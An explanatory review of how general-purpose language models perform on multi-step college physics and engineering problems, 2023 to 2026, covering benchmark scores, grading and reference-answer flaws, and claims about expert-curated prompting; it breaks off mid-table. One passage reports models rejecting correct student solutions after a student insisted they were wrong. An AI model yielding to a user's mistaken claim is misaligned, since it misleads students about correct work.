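# Errors of general-purpose language models on multi-step college STEM problems, and whether expert-curated knowledge corrects them

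## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting the next fragment, one at a time. It learns from a very large body of existing writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Most are general-purpose, meaning their developers train them on all kinds of text and do not tune them to one subject or course.

Students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) use language models heavily. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from an introductory course at Boston University in statics, the study of forces on structures at rest. Over the spring semester of 2026, the share of students who had never used a language model for engineering mechanics coursework fell from 33% to 6%. By the end, 84% believed they could judge whether a model's solution was correct.

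Much of the work in college STEM courses consists of multi-step problems, which require the solver to derive several results in turn to reach the answer. An intermediate result is a value or expression that the solver derives along the way and uses later. A mistake in an early one usually makes all the later results wrong. Researchers have often reported that general-purpose models fail on these problems, and some propose to correct the failures with knowledge from the people who teach the subject.

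### The claim and where it comes from

In May 2026, Lee, Bralin and colleagues at Purdue University expressed this view in *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback*, which describes a system that comments on students' written plans for a quiz problem. They tried it in a physics course of more than 1,000 students. To justify the design, they write that general-purpose models "often exhibit unreliable performance" in college STEM courses that require multi-step logic. Their remedy is grounding, which means making the model's output depend on supplied material as well as what it learned in training. Here the material is expert-curated knowledge, a term that covers formulas, solutions, rubrics or comments chosen or written by people who know the subject. They also say that grounding in expert annotations brings "significant benefits compared to persona-based prompt engineering", which means telling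 the model what role to play.

Lee and colleagues cite two papers as evidence of this unreliability. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), Arora, Singh and a co-author introduced JEEBench, a set of 515 mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination of the Indian Institutes of Technology. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and some small open models in May and June 2023. In *Physics Reasoner* (2024), which Lee and colleagues date to its conference publication in 2025, Pang, Hong and colleagues presented a system that supplies a model with formulas and checklists. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on problems from college textbooks.

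The two cited papers are weak support for a claim about how models perform now. The newest model in either paper dates from the spring of 2024, and JEEBench uses problems written for college applicants rather than college students. Lee and colleagues used a later model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, to classify their students' errors. Both cited papers also measure how well models solve problems, whereas the Purdue system comments on students' work as they solve them.

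The comparison with personas has no citation. Lee and colleagues report no run in which the model received only a persona, and the prompt they used in class itself opens with one ("You are an expert Physics Education Researcher and Cognitive Scientist"), followed by definitions of the common errors and instructor-annotated examples.

The three questions are whether models still fail on multi-step college problems, whether any failures come from missing physics knowledge or from mistakes in applying it, and whether curated knowledge helps more than a persona or some other generic prompt. The cause of the failures limits what any remedy can do, since a list of formulas is of little use to a model that already has the formulas but makes sign errors when using them.

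Lee and colleagues write about STEM, but their trial took place in one physics course, and most of the evidence on all three questions comes from physics and related areas of engineering. Much less of it covers chemistry, biology and computer science.

### Solving a problem and giving feedback on it

The Purdue quiz problem is a short example of how the two jobs differ. One block rests on another, a horizontal force pushes the lower block, and the two move together. The task is to find the force that the top block exerts on the bottom one.

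For example, suppose the top block has a mass of 2 kg, the bottom block has a mass of 3 kg, and a 10 N force pushes the bottom block to the right on a frictionless table. The blocks accelerate together at 10/(2 + 3) = 2 m/s². Only friction from the bottom block moves the top one, so that friction must be 2 × 2 = 4 N to the right. By Newton's third law, the top block pushes back on the bottom one with 4 N to the left. (It also presses down with its weight, but the question concerns only the horizontal force.) The solution has two intermediate results, the acceleration and the friction on the top block, and requires only knowledge of physics.

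Suppose a student answers 6 N to the left. That is the acceleration times the mass of the wrong block, which Lee and colleagues call a position error. An answer of 4 N to the right is a direction error, and 6 N to the right combines the two. A tutor must infer the likely confusion from the answer, or from a written plan with no numbers, and then draw attention to it without giving away the solution. This requires knowing the physics and having some knowledge of how students go wrong. A student who answers correctly may still need feedback. One Purdue student chose the right answer but left direction out of the written plan, and the instructor responded with a reminder about direction.

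Tests of both solving problems and checking solutions show that skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. Apostolakis and colleagues gave thirteen current models 200 problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars joined at their ends. They then showed each model a correct student solution to the same problem, along with a message from the student insisting that the solution was wrong and asking where the mistake was. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected a quarter of the correct solutions to problems it had solved. Apostolakis and colleagues used only one wording and never asked about correct work in a neutral tone, so some of these rejections may reflect a general tendency to doubt student work rather than deference to the student's claim.

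The same study has a more favourable result. When the student's work contained one planted error and the student simply asked whether it was right, every model flagged the work and named the faulty step at least 90% of the time. These conditions were easy because the solutions were typeset in numbered steps, there were only two kinds of error, and each kind nearly always occurred at the same step.

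In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues at University College London (2026) found that models from late 2025 solved nearly all of a set of undergraduate physics problems. Most models also marked perfect handwritten solutions almost exactly as a human did, but their marks for flawed solutions differed more from the human's. In one script, the student had used 0.16 m for a plate separation of 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip and gave four marks out of five, while the human marker gave one. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that another human might have been more lenient, so the gap can't all be attributed to model error. Across their small group of models, those that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at marking.

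Older work supports the same conclusion. *Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (2025) compared models' scores on science questions with ratings of their tutoring, and concluded that solving ability is necessary but not sufficient for good tutoring. *MathTutorBench* (2025) separates subject expertise from understanding the student's work and from framing a helpful reply, and found that specialising a model for teaching somewhat reduced its ability to solve problems. *TeachBench* (2026) tentatively suggests that help with one task may not carry over to the other. Models taught material from China's university entrance examination to simulated students, and adding example problems did not reliably improve the lessons, because the teaching shifted towards correcting errors specific to the examples. The students were language models, so the result is weak evidence about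 human students.

In physics, there is less evidence about models' feedback than about their problem solving. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) says that most feedback systems respond to conceptual questions and seldom to problems with several steps and real mathematics, partly because those are harder to assess. It also notes that models reproduce typical student misconceptions. A model that makes the same mistake as the student about the two blocks would have difficulty correcting it.

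### What each method adds

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. The simplest prompt for the two blocks would be the problem alone, which is a zero-shot prompt because it has no worked examples. The usual methods for improving on it differ in what they add.

| Method | What it adds for the two-block problem |
|---|---|
| Persona prompt | "You are an experienced physicist." |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | "Reason step by step before you give the answer." |
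| Program-of-thought prompt | "Write a Python program that computes the answer." The user's software then runs the program. |
| Few-shot examples | Three or four other problems with their solutions, such as one about two crates pushed along a floor |
| Retrieval | Passages that a search finds in a stored collection, such as a statement of Newton's third law |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing in the prompt. Developers train the model further, for instance on thousands of solved mechanics problems, which changes the numerical weights inside it. |

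For feedback, a few-shot example would instead consist of a student's plan for the problem, a label such as "direction error", and an instructor's comment on the plan.

Personas and chain-of-thought prompts are generic, because the same wording can be used whatever the subject of the question. A persona contains no subject matter, so any effect it has must come from changing how the model uses what it learned in training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, observes that assigning a role can have much the same effect as asking for a particular style. Personas are still a natural comparison because people use them so often. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected about 57,500 prompts from public software projects and found that role assignment made up over 45% of the prompting techniques in them.

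In practice, researchers mix these methods. Donaldson and colleagues told their models to act as a "top physics student" and to reason step by step. For marking, they told the models to act as physics professors and gave them a mark scheme. Pang and colleagues used a prompt that addressed the model as an excellent student majoring in physics and also supplied formulas and examples. Scores from such prompts cannot isolate the persona's effect.

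The names in the table also don't indicate where the added material came from. Few-shot examples may be written by an experienced instructor or by another model, and expert-curated knowledge can reach a model through examples, retrieval, fine-tuning or a fixed paragraph at the top of the prompt. If a model does better with annotated examples than with only a persona, the cause may be the instructors' insight, the definitions of the errors or simply seeing the expected format. To separate these, an experimenter has to change only the experts' material and keep the rest of the prompt the same. A stricter test would replace that material with examples of the same length and layout, written by someone who had never taught the course.

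### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long step-by-step working before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. These are called reasoning models. Most frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, now work this way, but none of the models in the two papers that Lee and colleagues cite do.

Testers can usually set how much working-out a model may produce, and this setting affects the score. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) capped it at 16,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, in *Classroom Final Exam*, a test built from real university homework and exams. In their truss study, Apostolakis and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 at medium effort because at high effort it sometimes used up its whole allowance before answering. They ran Claude Fable 5.1 at high effort. It scored 5.5 percentage points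 lower, and they could not say whether the model or the setting was responsible.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers. A person, a program or another model compares each response with the reference, and the score is normally the percentage that match. The criteria for a match vary, which the score alone does not show.

Suppose a model answers the two-block problem with 4.1 N to the left. Pang and colleagues would mark this right because they accept numbers within 5% of the reference. It would be wrong under the truss study's 1% tolerance. Donaldson and colleagues award marks for each stage of the working, as in an ordinary exam, and give none for a correct final number if the model forced faulty steps to produce it.

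Problems with several parts can also be scored in more than one way. Gao and colleagues list every value that a full answer must contain. Variable accuracy is the average share of these values that a model gets right, while question accuracy counts a problem as solved only if all of them are right. If the two-block problem asked for the acceleration, the size of the force and its direction, a model that got only the direction wrong would score two thirds on variable accuracy and zero on question accuracy. Across the models they tested, question accuracy was usually about five to seven points lower.

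Models can also answer the same question differently on different attempts, so some researchers ask each question several times. Mean@4 is the average accuracy over four attempts, and pass@4 is the share of questions that the model solves in at least one of the four. If a model solves 50 of 100 questions every time, another 20 once in four tries, and the remaining 30 never, its mean@4 is 55% and its pass@4 is 70%. A student who asks each question once should expect accuracy close to the mean@4.

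## How models have scored on college-level problems, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the best general-purpose models solved fewer than half of the college science problems that researchers gave them. By late 2025, they solved nearly all the undergraduate physics problems in some tests, at least when a problem needed no figure. The tests differ in difficulty and grading, so the improvement is easiest to judge where researchers reused the same questions or textbook.

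### Textbook and entrance-exam problems in 2023

*SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains 789 problems from ten textbooks often used in college physics, chemistry and mathematics courses. Each answer was a single number and counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference. On the problems without figures, GPT-4 had the best average, 43.2%, when the prompt included a few solved examples and the model could write Python programs for the calculations. Without examples or programs, GPT-4 scored 33.8%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 9.6%, and three open models between 1% and 6%. On the 94 problems with figures, the best result was 13.8%.

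Physics was the weakest subject. In its best run, GPT-4 scored 23% to 34% on the three physics textbooks, 35% to 57% on the four chemistry textbooks and 38% to 68% on the three mathematics textbooks. Wang and colleagues also used real exams from computer science and mathematics courses. GPT-4 earned 64% on a data mining midterm, where the students averaged 80%, and 43% on the final, where they averaged 73%.

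GPT-4 made two different errors on one of the chemistry problems, which was to find the ratio of the energy an object at room temperature radiates at 450 nm (blue light) to the energy it radiates at 700 nm (red light). The correct ratio is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. GPT-4 wrote down the right formula but miscalculated. When it wrote a program instead, it put one of the wavelengths in the wrong half of a fraction and got 3.95 × 10³³. That would mean a room-temperature object glows far more strongly in blue than in red, which is physically impossible.

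SciBench took more problems from *Fundamentals of Physics* by Halliday, Resnick and Walker, a standard introductory textbook, than from any other source. No model in 2023 got more than about 30% of the text-only problems from this book right. *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving* (Bralin and Rebello, 2026) tested o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on 1,203 odd-numbered problems from the book's twelfth edition. The model received each problem five times, with no persona, instructions or examples. It averaged 96% on text-only problems, 79% on problems with images and 90% overall.

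GPT-5 did the grading, and the researchers found 14 mistakes when they checked 600 of its decisions. Accuracy fell from 94% on problems rated easy in the textbook to 88% on medium ones and 84% on hard ones. It varied less by topic, from 87% in optics to 93% in thermodynamics. The comparison with 2023 is loose because the editions, problems and graders differ, but these differences could not plausibly explain a rise from 30% to 96%. Bralin is also one of the researchers who called general-purpose models unreliable in the Purdue paper.

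The other well-known test of 2023 was JEEBench, the set of Indian entrance-exam problems. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* reports that GPT-4 scored 30.9% overall with a plain prompt, against 10.5% for random guessing. GPT-4's scores by subject were 42% in chemistry, 35% in physics and 21% in mathematics. It reached 38.9% overall when the researchers told it to reason step by step, ran it eight times and combined the answers by vote.

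These percentages are better than they look, because the exam is extremely hard. The paper estimates that GPT-4, with some help deciding when to leave a question blank, would have placed around the 80th to 90th percentile of candidates in 2023.

They also read 100 of GPT-4's step-by-step solutions and recorded the first error in each:

| First error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Failed to bring in a concept or fact that the problem required | 34 |
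| Made a mistake in algebra or arithmetic | 30 |
| Had the right concept but turned it into the wrong equation or constraint | 15 |
| Misunderstood the problem | 1 |
| None | 20 |

About seven of the 80 flawed solutions still reached the right answer. Missing knowledge was GPT-4's most common first error in 2023, but it accounted for only 34 of the 80. Even those 34 cases are ambiguous, because a model can fail to use a concept that it could have stated if asked. The closest later results at pre-university level are from the American AP Physics exams, which are much easier. Models from 2025 averaged over 80% on them.

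*The Impact of AI in Physics Education* (2023) tested AI systems on physics ranging from British school exams to university modules. The best systems averaged around 50%, and the paper concludes that only weaker students would benefit from using them.

### Larger and harder tests in early 2025

Two much larger physics tests appeared in early 2025. *UGPhysics* (2025), by researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and elsewhere, has 5,520 text-only problems in 13 subjects, taken from undergraduate exercise books and presented in Chinese and in English translation. OpenAI's o1-mini scored highest of the 31 models tested, at 49.8%. A version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1 came second. According to the paper, o1-mini's main errors were flawed reasoning, missing knowledge and misapplied knowledge.

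To grade the answers, a program first compared each one with the reference by fixed rules, and GPT-4o then reviewed those the program had rejected. For numerical answers, the program allowed an error of 1% and ignored powers of ten, so that 55 ms would match 0.055 s. This means it would also have accepted an answer that was wrong by a factor of a thousand.

*PHYSICS* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,297 harder problems, taken from the exams that physics PhD students take before they start research. The passing mark in such exams is usually between 40% and 70%. The reference solutions average 5.4 reasoning steps, and about a quarter have more than ten. Algebra software checked whether each final answer was equivalent to the reference, with GPT-4o as a fallback, and models could earn partial credit on problems with several parts.

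OpenAI's o3-mini led the 33 models with 59.9%. It did best in quantum mechanics (66.0%) and electromagnetism (64.9%) and worst in atomic physics (52.4%) and optics (51.5%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.3%, o1-mini 43.6%, GPT-4o 36.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 34.7%. Half of the models scored 16.4% or less. These scores are not strictly comparable, because GPT-4o and Claude also had to answer problems that included figures, which text-only models skipped.

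Some of the low scores are hard to believe. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math scored 1.0%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 16.4%. Another model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output scored 6.8%, although a closely related model came second in *UGPhysics*. These gaps suggest problems with answer formats or length limits more than a lack of physics knowledge. Researchers at Yale have since audited how many of the errors recorded on benchmarks like these were actually made by the model.

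Scores also depend on which problems a test includes. Models scored only about 17% to 37% on PhysUniBench, another university physics test from 2025, but it excluded questions that models could already solve. The physics organisation FirstPrinciples points out that this makes overall accuracy look disproportionately low.

OpenAI has since replaced both o1-mini and o3-mini. Even at the time, a model that scored 60% on PhD exams could do near-perfect work on ordinary undergraduate ones. When University College London tested o3-mini at a high effort setting in early 2025, the model scored 99% in both mechanics and quantum mechanics and 91% in electromagnetism.

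### The University College London tests

Donaldson and colleagues began with 30 exam-style questions, ten in each subject. Each model answered every question three times, and people marked the answers using a mark scheme. In late 2025 they gave newer models 18 of the same questions and 15 new ones that required information from a diagram. They used the same prompt template in every round.

| Test and model | Mechanics | Electromagnetism | Quantum mechanics |
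|---|---|---|---|
| **30 questions, November 2024 to February 2025** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 55.7% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.2% | 74.6% | 87.5% |
| o1 | 90.4% | 77.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 94.9% | 75.8% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 89.0% | 98.5% |
| o3-mini-high | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.8% |
| **18 of those questions, November to December 2025** | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.2% | 94.6% | 100% |
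| GPT-5.1 | 98.7% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 96.6% | 97.7% |
| **15 new questions with diagrams, November to December 2025** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 87.4% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 94.6% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 100% | 96.3% |

Much of the early weakness in electromagnetism came from a single question, worth 11 of the 88 marks, that required reading a circuit diagram. Models released in 2024 mostly earned between 12% and 15% on it. In another question, nearly every model calculated the magnetic flux correctly but lost the last of the 11 marks by giving the wrong direction for the induced current. Models also lost some marks for not stating that light is an electromagnetic wave, which was a quirk of the mark scheme.

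The earlier models had trouble with a mechanics problem that involved balancing several forces. In relativity, they misapplied the Lorentz transformation, which converts the times and positions that one observer measures into those of another observer moving relative to the first. One problem required the inverse transformation, but the models kept using the standard form, which is far more common in physics texts.

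The 18-question set left out the circuit question and the problem with several forces, so part of the apparent rise in scores between the two rounds comes from easier questions. The scores were also so close to 100% that the set could no longer distinguish between the strongest models. In electromagnetism, for instance, GPT-5.1 lost an average of one mark out of 49. The diagram questions are better evidence of progress because they include a new version of the circuit problem. Gemini 3.0 Pro got full marks on that problem, while GPT-5.1 still made small mistakes in reading the circuit.

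### AP Physics exams

Advanced Placement (AP) courses teach first-year college material to American high-school students, who can earn college credit through the exams. *How Well Do AI Systems Solve AP Physics?* (Paul, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on the free-response questions from the two algebra-based physics exams for 2015 to 2025, except 2020. Physics 1 is mainly mechanics, and Physics 2 includes electricity, optics, thermodynamics and modern physics. Three physicists marked every response using the official scoring guidelines.

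| Model | Physics 1 | Physics 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4.1 mini | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 91.2% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 91.7% | 84.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.7% | 92.0% |

The models tested were the free or standard versions that students would normally use, so the scores do not represent the best models of late 2025. Scores depended heavily on the exam year. On Physics 1, all four models scored between 97.8% and 100% on the 2021 exam but between 71.9% and 76.4% on the 2017 exam. The differences between models on Physics 1 could be due to chance, but on Physics 2, Gemini and DeepSeek did reliably better than Claude.

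Human students do considerably worse than the models. Students averaged 51% on the 2025 AP Physics 1 free-response questions, based on the average marks in the College Board's *AP Physics 1 Scoring Statistics* (2025), while the four models scored between 73.0% and 97.7%. For Physics 2, the student average was 65% (*AP Physics 2 Scoring Statistics*, College Board, 2025).

Most of the recurring mistakes involved diagrams, graphs or directions in space, but a few did not. In a 2017 question about water flowing through a pipe, for example, several models left out the effect of height when they applied Bernoulli's equation, which relates pressure, speed and height in a moving fluid. The chatbots lost other marks partly because the prompt told them to describe any required graph in words, and their descriptions sometimes omitted a feature such as the amplitude of an oscillation.

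### Engineering, chemistry and mathematics

Outside physics, the recent results are mostly from engineering. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (Culleton and Chang, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 and Gemini on two-dimensional statics problems. The test is weak because the researchers had ChatGPT generate its own questions after it did poorly on three-dimensional textbook problems. They kept 25 of these questions. ChatGPT-5 solved all 25 as text, 17 (68%) when the researchers redrew them as diagrams, and 15 (60%) when they also changed the numbers. Gemini solved 15 of the text versions and none of the ten that required several steps.

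ChatGPT solved all ten of Culleton and Chang's multi-step problems as text but only four as diagrams. This suggests that its main difficulty is image recognition, although Culleton and Chang conclude that it is multi-step reasoning. ChatGPT solved six with changed numbers, but with so few questions, a difference of two could easily be chance. A model also has an obvious advantage on questions it wrote itself. The truss study by Apostolakis and colleagues, in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved nearly every problem, is much better evidence about statics.

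*Evaluation of Generative AI Models to Support Student Critical Thinking* (Guo, Opara and Chen, 2026) used 360 problems from an electric circuits textbook, 20 from each of its 18 chapters. A trained student assessor scored the models' solutions on up to six aspects, such as formula selection and numerical accuracy. The table shows how often each model received the maximum score on every aspect that applied.

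| Type of problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (about 107 problems) | 90.7% | 90.7% | 85.4% |
| Circuit diagram (about 230) | 74.8% | 65.7% | 41.2% |
| Plot or waveform (about 23) | 82.6% | 91.3% | 66.7% |

GPT-5 averaged 3.92 out of 4 for choosing and applying formulas and 3.73 for calculation accuracy, so a list of formulas could help very little.

Guo and colleagues' finding that 103 of the problems were difficult for all three models looks like an artefact of the scoring. Three of the six aspects scored concern figures, and the averages appear to count them as zero when a problem has no figure. A perfect solution to a text-only problem would then average 2 out of 4. The 103 problems average 1.97. The textbook sample also contains almost the same number of text-only problems, and the models did best on those.

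There is much less evidence for chemistry and mathematics courses. SciBench's scores by textbook are from 2023 and mostly measure GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to current models. Physics results may not apply to these subjects either. In *UGPhysics*, models with extra training in mathematics did only slightly better than their general-purpose counterparts, which suggests that skill in one subject can be a poor predictor of skill in another. Claims about college STEM as a whole therefore rest mainly on results from physics and two branches of engineering.

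### What newer models fixed by themselves

The 2026 studies did not give the models formulas, solved problems or instructors' comments. Some prompts assigned the model a persona and asked for step-by-step work. Donaldson and colleagues did this in every round, so their prompt cannot be the reason later models did better.

Routine calculation improved most clearly. In 2023, GPT-4 often chose a suitable formula and then made a mistake in the algebra or arithmetic. Such mistakes must have become uncommon by the time of o4-mini, which solved 96% of the text-only problems in an introductory textbook without using a calculator or running a program. Gaps in physics knowledge must also have become rare at this level, since o4-mini failed on only about 4% of its attempts for any reason.

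Memorisation could explain some of this, because solutions to popular textbooks circulate widely. It is less likely to explain Gemini 3.0 Pro's scores of 96% to 100% on the new diagram questions at University College London.

Errors in setting up a problem became less common too. By early 2025, o3-mini-high lost only about one mark in 97 on the ten original mechanics questions, including the one with several forces. On a later question with a diagram, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated a horizontal force on a block as if it pointed along the slope, as the force does in many textbook problems. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro generally got the direction right.

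In late 2025, models still occasionally got the direction of an induced current wrong, and problems with figures remained harder for most models. Even the best models still score well below full marks on more demanding university material, such as Gao and colleagues' *Classroom Final Exam*.

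## How many recorded errors are the model's own

A benchmark records an error when the grader does not match the model's answer to the reference answer. The mistake may be in the model's answer, the grading, the reference answer or the question itself. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) reports an audit of six physics benchmarks, carried out mostly by physicists at Yale University. For four of the benchmarks, the auditors examined 250 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol that the graders had rejected, and judged the model to be at fault in 12.

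### Three sources of error

The auditors gave each case one of three labels. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference answer. A grader error is a right answer that the grader marks wrong. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or the reference, such as a contradiction, a wrong reference answer, or a missing assumption that the solver needs but cannot infer.

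Suppose the correct answer to the two-block problem is 4 N to the left. If a model answers 6 N to the left, that is a model error. If the model defines right as positive and the grader rejects its answer of −4 N, that is a grader error. If the question leaves out the mass of the top block, or the reference answer wrongly gives the direction as right, that is a benchmark error.

The auditors checked the question and reference first, and if either was faulty, they labeled the case a benchmark error. The model's answer could also be wrong in these cases.

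### How the audit worked

UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics consist mainly of ordinary exercises and exam problems. UGPhysics is the closest of the six benchmarks to college coursework, PHYBench ranges from high-school to Physics Olympiad problems, and PRISM-Physics has more advanced ones. Specialists wrote original questions for the other three: HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects), CMT-Benchmark (the theory of condensed matter, such as solids) and CritPt (research-level problems).

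Ansari and colleagues used only text questions with a definite final answer. They took 100 random questions each from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, the 100 PHYBench questions with public solutions, and 202 questions from HLE-Physics. GPT-5.6 Sol had one attempt at each UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics question. It had up to five at each PHYBench and HLE-Physics question, and the auditors reviewed only the questions on which the grader rejected every attempt.

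Physics PhD students then reviewed the rejected answers in their areas of expertise. They saw the question, the reference solution, the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. Of the 250 cases, 196 had two reviewers each, and a third review settled any disagreement. The other 54 had one reviewer each.

For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists examined every question in the chosen set, regardless of how the model had answered. They could not count grader errors because they did not have the original graders' results for each question.

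| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 22 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 56 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 74 |
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 98 |
| **These four** | **143** | **95** | **12** | **250** |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 32 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 26 |
| **All six** | **194** | **95** | **19** | **308** |

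Model errors make up 4.8% of the cases in the first four benchmarks and 6.2% across all six. The first figure is more meaningful because the totals for the other two, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, include every flawed question, even if the original grader had accepted the model's answer. In undergraduate physics, 1 of the 22 cases is a model error, but with so few cases, a true share of 10% or more would not be surprising.

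### Right answers that the grader rejected

One PHYBench problem has three identical balls, each of weight P, touching one another on a smooth table. A rope ties them together at the height of their centres, and a fourth identical ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron. Its sloping edges make an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3) and whose sine is 1/√3. The three bottom balls share the weight of the top one, so each contact force N satisfies 3N√(2/3) = P, which gives N = P/√6. The horizontal part of this force pushes each bottom ball outwards with N/√3 = P/(3√2). The rope leaves each ball in two directions 60° apart and so pulls it inwards with 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Setting the two equal gives

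T = P/(3√2 × √3) = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The reference was √6P/18, which is the same quantity, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows:

P/(3√6) = √6P/(3 × 6) = √6P/18 ≈ 0.136P.

PHYBench's grader gave the answer zero. It uses Expression Edit Distance, which compares the structure of two formulas, so it can penalise a right answer written in a different form. Grader errors account for 40 of the 56 rejected PHYBench answers.

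In a PRISM-Physics problem about a diver slowing down in water, the model's depth formula was (m/b) ln(1 + (bV₀/m)t), which is equal to the reference formula, (m/b) ln(1 + bV₀t/m). The other parts of the answer also matched, but the score was again zero.

UGPhysics had only three grader errors, probably because a language model reviews the grader's rejections. Ansari and colleagues replaced the original reviewer, GPT-4o, with a frontier model, so the original grader may have rejected more right answers for the benchmark's first published scores.

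### Flawed questions and how experts repaired them

Some of the flaws are obvious. One PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector and lists three possible times, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the answer could not be determined, while the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds. An HLE-Physics question has a reference answer of −√2 for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the ratio cannot be either. The correct answer is 2 − √2, and the reference answer came from an arithmetic mistake in the last step.

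A UGPhysics question about a mass on a damped spring is more debatable. It asks whether the mass can ever return to its equilibrium position faster with weak damping than with critical damping, which brings it to rest as fast as possible without overshooting. The reference answer is no, and the model's was yes. The model was right about the question as worded, because a weakly damped mass can reach the equilibrium position sooner and then overshoot it. However, the intended question may have been about returning without overshoot.

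Ansari and colleagues dropped flawed questions from the first four benchmarks. In CMT-Benchmark, specialists instead repaired 29 of the 30 flawed questions, and in CritPt they repaired 19 of 21. One of the CritPt questions asks for the lowest energy of a small Kitaev honeycomb model, a grid of interacting quantum spins, when the interaction strength is 1. Physicists write the interaction with either Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. Each term multiplies two of them, so the two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and the original question did not specify which to use. The specialist added the formula

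H = −Σσˣσˣ − Σσʸσʸ − Σσᶻσᶻ,

with one sum for each of the three types of link between neighbouring spins, and specified that σ stands for the Pauli matrices. The rest of the question stayed the same.

### Scores after correction

The researchers then ran the models again on the remaining questions and used a language model to grade the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after correction. Each score is the average of four attempts (mean@4), except for the earlier CritPt scores, which average five attempts and come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models.

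| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 7.5% → 84.8% | 11.3% → 87.8% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
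| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

None of the models had tools on the first three benchmarks. On the last three, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had tools and Gemini did not, so Gemini's lower scores there can't be fairly compared with theirs.

The scores rose for different reasons. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, most of the increase comes from better grading. Dropping 13 PHYBench questions could not by itself have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 26.5% to more than about 30%. On HLE-Physics, dropping questions could explain the whole increase. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 right answers. If all of those were among the 116 questions that were kept, the score would be 82%, slightly higher than the corrected score. The result therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right to reject the other 86 questions.

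CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison because Ansari and colleagues used the same grader before and after the revision and kept 49 of the 50 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose by 26 percentage points.

For CritPt, the specialists had to derive their own reference answers because the official ones are not public. Even with the original wording, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 questions they examined. If it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% on the full set, still twice the published figure, so the choice of questions cannot explain the gap. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of it to differences in evaluation.

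They also tested three open models, which anyone can download, on the specialist benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
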